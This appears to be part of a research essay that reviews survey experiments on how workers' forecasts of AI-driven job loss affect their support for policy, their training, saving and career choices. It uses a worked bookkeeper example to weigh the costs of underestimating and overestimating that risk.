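Haslberger and colleagues found that people can become more supportive of social policy without becoming more afraid for their own jobs. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely or never used them. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and asked the other 537 not to.

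Those in the ChatGPT group were no more likely than the others to expect to lose their job within five years, either to technology or to someone better at using it. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both for people like them and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they were more supportive of government-provided training. They were also more likely to say the government should guarantee jobs and a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed, although these differences were marginally significant.

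According to Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT led people to expect gains for themselves and disruption for others, and to want the government to help the people disrupted. If this is right, using ChatGPT could both widen the self-other gap and increase support for safeguards.

The experiment is good evidence that support for training can rise without fear for one's own job. The evidence for sociotropic concern is weaker, because the researchers did not ask participants how many other people they expected to lose their jobs. They also registered only the insurance hypotheses before collecting data and added the sociotropic ones later. Participants who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI's overall effects, which does not suggest that they had become more worried about other people. They may have supported training because they thought everyone should learn to use a helpful tool.

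Differences between men and women also complicate the sociotropic explanation. Using ChatGPT increased men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and reduced women's by about the same amount. The increase in support for training came entirely from men. Concern for others doesn't explain why women became less willing to help the unemployed. Self-interest might, because 7% of women in the ChatGPT group feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 13% in the other group. Among men, the shares were 10% and 8%. These groups are small, but the insurance account fits men and women separately better than it fits the whole sample.

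Arntz and colleagues tried to change people's general forecasts by telling some respondents about a study of 17 countries in which robots had not significantly reduced total employment. This lowered fear of higher unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations but barely changed respondents' fear for their own jobs. If worry about overall unemployment sustains support for safeguards, the reassurance should have reduced that support, but it had no significant average effect on policy preferences.

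The average effect combined different responses from people with different views of technology. After reading the evidence, those who already expected technology to increase the value of human work wanted less government intervention, while those who expected no change wanted slightly more. Pessimists did not change their policy preferences, although their fear of unemployment fell the most. The economists suggest that pessimists also became less convinced that machines could replace people, which may have made them more confident that labour-market policies could work. A later version of the paper still reports opposing effects on policy demand (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024).

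The lack of an average effect is only weak evidence against sociotropic concern, because fear changed so little. Among Americans, each standard deviation of fear for one's own job seemed to add 0.14 standard deviations of support. If general fear has the same effect, a fall of 0.15 standard deviations in fear would reduce support by only about 0.02, far less than the experiment could detect.

Another group in the same experiment read that robots had shifted employment from less qualified to more qualified workers. College graduates who read this wanted more programmes to help people into work and more measures against poverty, even though the evidence suggested that people like them would gain. Sociotropic concern would produce this pattern, but the result was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Golin and Rauh also mention an experiment by Jeffrey in which drawing attention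 to fairness when discussing automation increased support for redistribution.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different beliefs by different amounts, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The table shows each experiment's results for the three kinds of safeguard, along with Kurer and Häusermann's correlations.

| Study | What differed between people | Income support | Retraining | Limits on automation |
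|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurer and Häusermann | Own-job forecast (not an experiment) | Higher support for unemployment benefits among workers who felt at risk | No higher support | Not asked |
| Golin and Rauh | Other workers' average forecast, shown to half the sample | Support rose with bad news | Support rose with very bad news and fell with very good news | Not asked, but the preferred tax on robots' income rose slightly |
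| Menon and Zhang | Date when AI could replace workers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Use of ChatGPT | Slightly higher support | Higher support | Lower support |
| Arntz and colleagues | Evidence that robots had not reduced employment | No average effect | No average effect | Not asked |

Golin and Rauh told each worker a percentage for her occupation and how far it was from her own estimate. Some saw figures more than 50 points above their estimates. Menon and Zhang gave everyone in a group the same date for a broad technological change, so respondents could accept the date without concluding anything about their own jobs. Unsurprisingly, the personal figures affected policy preferences more.

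People who read a warning about AI learn what it may do to jobs, while people who spend an hour using ChatGPT mostly learn that it can help with their own. This may also be why Gallego and colleagues' respondents became more favourable to slowing technology, while Haslberger and colleagues' participants became less favourable to limiting AI. ChatGPT in July 2023 was far less capable than AI agents in 2026, and people who watch an agent complete a day's work may draw more worrying conclusions.

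Existing benefits may also affect support for safeguards. Arntz and colleagues found that fear for one's own job was more closely linked to policy preferences in the United States than in Germany. They suggest this is because Germans already feel better protected. Concern about society as a whole may also vary, since the direction of the gap differed between countries in Jacobs's survey.

### Whether the gap reduces support

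The gap has not stopped people from wanting government action. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that respondents knew little about the subject, but pessimism about its effects on the labour market was widespread and demand for government intervention was substantial. They also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, which takes slightly more effort than answering a survey question. They describe AI as an issue that had not yet strongly polarised voters in advanced democracies.

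Substantial demand for safeguards is consistent with sociotropic concern, but it does not show how much more people would want if they feared for their own jobs. To find out, researchers would have to raise people's estimates of the risk to their own jobs without changing their estimates for comparable workers. They could tell a bookkeeper that firms like her employer are automating faster than others, but give her and a control group the same figure for bookkeepers as a whole. They would then need to measure p, q and her policy preferences.

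None of these experiments isolated the gap in this way, so the idea that it reduces support for safeguards remains an assumption. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the automation risk of their own jobs and examines the effect on their economic anxiety and policy preferences. This comes closer to isolating the gap, but information about a person's job can also change what she believes about the risk to everyone else who does it.

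The idea that feeling safe reduces support for safeguards is most plausible for income support. Workers who felt at risk wanted higher unemployment benefits in Kurer and Häusermann's survey, and bad news increased support for redistribution in Golin and Rauh's experiment. But both effects were small, so a gap of 10 or 20 points probably doesn't reduce support by much. People became more supportive of retraining after using ChatGPT even though they felt no less safe, which makes it harder to argue that feeling safe is the obstacle. The evidence on support for limiting automation is too mixed to draw a conclusion.

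Correcting workers' beliefs could reduce support for safeguards. If a government publicised Dixon's finding that only about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI, many people who think their own risk is much higher would see this as good news. Golin and Rauh's respondents became less willing to fund retraining and income support for the poor when they received very good news about their own risk. Workers who think their risk is near zero might see the 3% figure as mildly bad news, but a change of two or three percentage points would hardly affect what they want from government.

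## How the gap affects training, saving and job changes

Suppose a bookkeeper can take a $3,000 course that would prevent a $30,000 loss if AI replaced her. The course is worth the money if her risk of being replaced is above 10%. If she thinks her risk is 5%, she will expect the course to save her only $1,500 on average and turn it down. If her risk is actually 15%, the course would save her $4,500 on average, so turning it down leaves her an average of $1,500 worse off, after accounting for the fee.

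However, correcting her belief often makes no difference. If her true risk is 8%, she should decline the course whether she believes the risk is 5% or 8%. If the course would prevent only a quarter of the loss, it is worth the price only when her risk is above 40%. If she doesn't have $3,000, or needs training that only her employer could provide and doesn't, a better forecast would worry her more without helping her prepare.

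This calculation leaves out other people's risk. A bookkeeper should take the course if she puts her own risk at 15% and her colleagues' at 40%, and decline it if she puts both at 5%. The gap matters mainly if comparing herself with others changes her forecast for her own job, for instance if she starts from an alarming figure for bookkeepers and lowers it too far for herself. Her forecast for colleagues also affects how much she should expect to lose, because if many of them lose their jobs at the same time, they will compete with her for the same vacancies. If that doubles her loss to $60,000, the course pays for itself at any risk above 5%.

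### Telling workers how automatable their jobs are

German workers in highly automatable occupations say they are more willing to train after learning how much of the work technology could already do. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner asked 3,012 employed people in May and June 2022 what percentage of their occupation's core tasks could be automated. They compared the answers with ratings from the Job-Futuromat, the official tool for rating automatability. About two-thirds of respondents guessed too low, 21% guessed too high and 11% came within five percentage points.

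A randomly chosen group then saw the tool's figure for their own occupation. Afterwards, everyone estimated their chance of taking at least 120 hours of further training within two years, and their chance of retraining for a different occupation.

| | Occupations under 50% automatable | Occupations at least 50% automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Median automatability | 25% | 75% |
| Median guess | 20% | 30% |
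| Stated chance of further training, without the figure | 44.1% | 37.6% |
| Effect of seeing the figure | −0.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Stated chance of retraining, without the figure | 28.8% | 25.6% |
| Effect of seeing the figure | +1.5 points | +5.2 points |

Workers in the more automatable occupations guessed only slightly higher figures than other workers, so their guesses were much further from the truth. After seeing the correct figure, they were willing to give up 2.6 percentage points more of their pay while training (the average without the figure was 9.6% of pay). Only people under 60 and those without a university entrance qualification became clearly more willing to train or retrain.

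Lergetporer and colleagues calculate that the information closed 95.5% of the difference in willingness to take further training between the two groups of occupations. The percentages in the table show a smaller reduction of 4.7 points out of 6.5, or about 72%. The higher figure probably comes from their statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between workers. The difference between the two groups' responses is no longer statistically significant once the economists correct for the number of outcomes they tested, but the increase of about five points in the more automatable occupations remains significant.

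These workers only partly applied the figure to their own jobs. Those who did not see it thought technology could do 30% of their core tasks. Those who saw it answered about 43%, still far below the median of 75% for their occupations. They may have thought their own job was unusual, which would be comparative optimism, or they may not have believed the figure. The economists did not ask them for a new estimate for their occupation, so we can't tell which.

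When asked which occupation they would retrain for, people who had seen the figure chose ones about as automatable as those the control group chose. A clerk who learns that her job is highly automatable, but not which other jobs are less so, could spend a year retraining and be no safer.

About 77% of respondents already agreed that training helps people keep pace with economic change. Respondents' reasons for not taking part included money (45%), a lack of support from their employer (45%) and a lack of time (35%). Learning how easily their jobs could be automated removes none of these obstacles. Employers matter especially because 72% of further training in Germany takes place within companies.

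At the end of the survey, Lergetporer and colleagues offered everyone information about courses and ways to pay for them. This was the only point at which respondents could act instead of stating an intention. Only 39% chose to see the information, and those who had learned their occupation's automatability were no more likely to do so than the rest. Some who declined may have missed out on funding, since the Federal Employment Agency can pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on the size of the company.

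Golin and Rauh showed workers a chance of losing their job rather than a share of tasks, and detected no effect on retraining intentions in the United States. Workers may see training as a more natural response to changing tasks than to a job that might disappear.

### Changing forecasts for jobs in general

In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to change the general forecast instead. In May and June 2024 they surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan, and analysed about 4,100 responses. One group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and the other read the same sentence with 47%. Both numbers came from estimates of the share of jobs exposed to automation, but the economists wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents might find "exposed" ambiguous.

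Respondents estimated what share of jobs in society AI would replace, both before and after reading the sentence. For the ten-year forecast, 59% of the Japanese and 46% of the Americans gave the same answer both times.

In Japan, 75% of people who read the higher number said they wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. Aoki and colleagues found no clear effect in either country on whether people not yet learning about AI wanted to start.

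The economists also estimate that a Japanese worker who raised her one-year forecast by one percentage point became 4.9 points more likely to want to use AI. Taken literally, a ten-point increase in the forecast would turn nearly half of all workers into willing users. The estimate is so large because the information barely changed one-year forecasts. They estimate that reading 47% instead of 14% raised forecasts by only about one point, so they attribute nearly the whole five-point difference in intentions to that one point. The five-point difference between the two groups is more useful than the estimated effect of each point of forecast.

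The information affected people's economic outlook differently in the two countries. Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement also expected higher inflation, which Aoki and colleagues think may reflect expected investment in AI. Americans instead expected less demand for their own job over the following year, though this effect was only marginally significant overall and was stronger among people with degrees. News about jobs in general may therefore make workers more pessimistic about their own jobs, but these Americans did not respond by planning to learn about AI or use it.

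Good news about jobs in general seems to have no more effect on people's plans. Lergetporer and colleagues point out that when Arntz and colleagues reassured people about robots, it did not change what those people said they would do in the labour market. The bookkeeper's calculation predicts both results, because people prepare only for their own risk.

### Paying for a safer career

People weigh automation risk heavily when someone tells them what it is. In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) asked 5,952 Swiss residents to imagine having a 40-year-old son or daughter. Respondents chose the career they would prefer for their child from each of seven pairs. The careers differed in education, seniority, salary and the chance (30%, 45% or 60%) that technology would completely replace the occupation within ten years.

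The economists used these choices to work out how much salary respondents would give up for a lower risk. On average, respondents would accept about 15,000 to 16,000 Swiss francs less a year, or 17% to 19% of the median salary, for a risk ten percentage points lower. They would give up only about 1,300 to 1,500 francs for a post in top management. People over 50 would give up more salary for a lower risk than people under 35, and people with degrees would give up less than those without.

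These amounts are too large to take at face value. Paying 15,333 francs a year for ten years, or about 153,000 francs in total, to avoid a 10% chance of losing an occupation breaks even only if the loss would cost more than 1.5 million francs, about 17 years of median pay. Some parents might be that cautious, but the respondents were choosing for an imaginary child and gave up no real money. Cattaneo and colleagues defend the method by citing an experiment in which job preferences stated in a similar survey closely matched real choices at a call centre, but that experiment did not involve automation.

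Respondents knew each career's automation risk and were told to assume that the careers were otherwise the same, so comparative optimism could not affect their choices. Those choices suggest that workers who do little to prepare for automation are not simply indifferent to it. They may think their own risk is low, or see nothing useful they could do about it.

Young people seem to take automation into account in real decisions. Cattaneo and colleagues cite one study in which prospective apprentices moved away from language-heavy and other cognitive occupations after the release of ChatGPT, and another in which young people responded to industrial robots by enrolling in college. At that age, people can change direction before they have spent years on a particular skill. In a late-2025 survey by the American nonprofit Jobs for the Future, 40% of early-career workers had changed their career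 plans because of AI or were considering it, compared with 19% of more experienced workers (Reese, 2026, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees*). These figures include people who were only considering a change, so the share who had made one must be smaller.

### Who trains in practice

The workers whose tasks are easiest to automate tend to train the least. Heß and colleagues, cited by Lergetporer and colleagues, found that 27% of German employees with the most routine work had taken part in further training, compared with 41% of those with less routine work. TECHNEQUALITY, a European research project, found that in 14 countries people doing routine tasks were less likely to take part in job-related training, even after allowing for differences between workers and workplaces. In the other countries it studied, it found no relationship or the opposite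 one.

Lergetporer and colleagues think mistaken beliefs help to explain why workers at high risk from automation train less. Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, reach a different conclusion from a survey of 1,719 Dutch employees. They found that high-risk workers learned less because they were less inclined to learn and saw fewer opportunities for education and less support at work. Differences in how much risk workers perceived from automation did not explain the gap in learning.

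Both conclusions could be correct. In the German survey, workers in very automatable occupations guessed nearly the same figures as everyone else. Beliefs that hardly differ between two groups can't explain why one group trains less, even if correcting those beliefs would persuade more people to train. If Dutch workers' perceptions are similarly uniform, that would explain why Jansen and colleagues found that perceptions played no role in the training gap. The Dutch results suggest that much of the problem would remain if workers were only given information, because they would still lack time, courses and encouragement.

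Reese reports that 36% of American workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier. Employers may be providing less support, or the tools may be advancing faster than the training.

People's stated plans probably also overstate how much they will train. German workers who weren't shown the automatability figure put their chance of taking at least 120 hours of training within two years at 41% on average. But the average course within a company lasts 29 hours, and 37% of respondents had never done any further training. Even if the 4.6-point rise in willingness turned fully into enrolment, only about one in 22 workers in highly automatable occupations would train as a result. Lergetporer and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether such intentions lead to training.

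The case for enrolling also depends on whether training works. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examined 1.9 million periods of occupational training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024. It compared trainees with similar people who had received only help with job hunting. Training added about $1,000 per quarter to the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI before 2020, and about $3,000 by 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations.

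*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found less encouraging results in more than 23 million participation records from the same federal programme. It reports that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many went back to their old field. Wages often rose, but perhaps only because people who have just lost a job tend to recover some of their earnings anyway. Most of these participants had probably not received occupational training, since this analysis covers many more records than the other. The two analyses also measure exposure differently, one by AI's ability to do a job's tasks and the other by how routine the tasks are. Training may therefore help people change occupation even though the programme as a whole seldom does.

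If training still raises earnings when someone takes it after seeking help from a public employment programme, a worker loses less by waiting to train. A bookkeeper who declines the $3,000 course now may be able to take a publicly funded one if she loses her job. She would go without wages in the meantime, but her decision to wait would not show that she underestimated her risk.

### Saving

American workers who were worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjusting for income, recent saving and many other differences. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) report this in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, using the same Boston Fed questions as Bracha and colleagues.

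Economists usually predict that people who see trouble coming will save more. But a worker can save only if she has money left over. In 2025, 35% of workers who could no longer afford the goods and services they had bought the year before expected to save a smaller share of their earnings, compared with 11% of those who still could. Workers who both faced rising costs and feared AI were the most likely to expect a fall. Some worried workers may also have expected to lose their income within the year, in which case a lower saving rate would be a realistic forecast rather than a failure to prepare.

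Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found in *Threats of AI?* that workers in Luxembourg who saw more risk from AI and other technologies put more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people in the kinds of jobs that tend to be less secure. Lee and colleagues looked at contributions to one kind of account, whereas the Americans were forecasting their total saving. Pension savings are also a poor safeguard against losing a job at 40 if the saver can't withdraw them until retirement.

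One advantage of accessible savings over training is that they help whatever the reason for a job loss. A bookkeeper who saves $3,000 can use it if AI replaces her, her firm closes or she falls ill, and she still has the money if her forecast about AI is wrong. Saving is therefore a sensible precaution for people who don't know their risk.

### Who could recover from losing a job

Underestimating the risk harms some workers much more than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations, covering about 96% of the US workforce, on how well their workers could cope with displacement. The score combines workers' savings and other liquid wealth, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, how concentrated jobs are where they live, and the share aged 55 or over.

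Occupations with high exposure to AI tended to score higher on capacity to adapt. The most exposed quarter of occupations employed 37.1 million people, 26.5 million of them in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million worked in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for Brookings by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), lists software developers, lawyers and financial managers among the better-placed occupations. The vulnerable 6.1 million are largely office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and about 86% are women.

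These differences change the risk at which preparation becomes worthwhile. If losing her job would cost a lawyer $10,000 because she has savings and soon finds other work, a $3,000 course that prevents the loss pays only if her risk is above 30%. If it would cost a receptionist in a small town $60,000, the same course pays above 5%. If both expect a 10% chance of losing their jobs, the lawyer has good reason to do nothing and the receptionist has good reason to enrol, although the receptionist is less likely to have $3,000 to spend.

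Older workers have particular reason to be careful. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. People with savings can search longer and cut their spending less, although there is little evidence that a longer search leads to better pay.

The scores describe occupations, so they miss differences between workers with the same job title, which can be large. Most of the research behind the scores also studied local layoffs, after which similar jobs were still available elsewhere. Manning and colleagues warn that the scores may be less informative if AI affects several related occupations at once. A software developer's transferable skills would then help her less, because the jobs that use them might be disappearing too.

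### The costs of too much fear

Overestimating the risk can be just as expensive as underestimating it. If the bookkeeper believes her risk is 15% when it is really 5%, she will pay $3,000 for a course that saves her $1,500 on average. She loses the same $1,500 as a bookkeeper who makes the opposite mistake. Overestimating is a realistic danger because workers have tended to overestimate even ordinary job loss.

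Changing careers unnecessarily costs far more than taking an unnecessary training course. Suppose the bookkeeper moves to a safer job that pays $5,000 a year less, or $50,000 less over ten years. If losing her present job would cost her $150,000, the move is worthwhile only if her risk of losing it over those ten years is above one in three. If she thinks the risk is 40% but it is really 10%, she gives up $50,000 to avoid an average loss of $15,000. She may also enjoy the new job less and have little use for what she learned in the old one.

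Information about automation could encourage such mistakes. The Germans who saw a high automatability figure became more worried that their job would no longer exist in a few years, which the figure does not predict. They were also slightly more likely to name a lower-paid occupation when asked what they would retrain for, although this was only marginally significant. Telling people what share of their tasks technology could do may replace one misjudgement with another if they are not also told how seldom this has led to dismissal.

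Very pessimistic workers may also stop training for their current job. Among Germans who had not seen the official figure, those who thought technology could do a larger share of tasks said they were more likely to take further training, but only up to a share of about 50%. Above that, the likelihood fell, while interest in retraining for another occupation kept rising. This is sensible if the occupation really is disappearing, but a worwho is wrong about that will neglect skills she still needs. A more hopeful view, even an inaccurate one, might have kept her learning.

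Optimism may likewise help people keep looking for work after they lose a job. Workers tend to overestimate their chances of finding an equally good one, and a jobseeker who knew the real odds might send fewer applications. But the same optimism can hurt workers if they decide, while still employed, that they don't need savings. It can also lead jobseekers to turn down a reasonable offer because they expect a better one.
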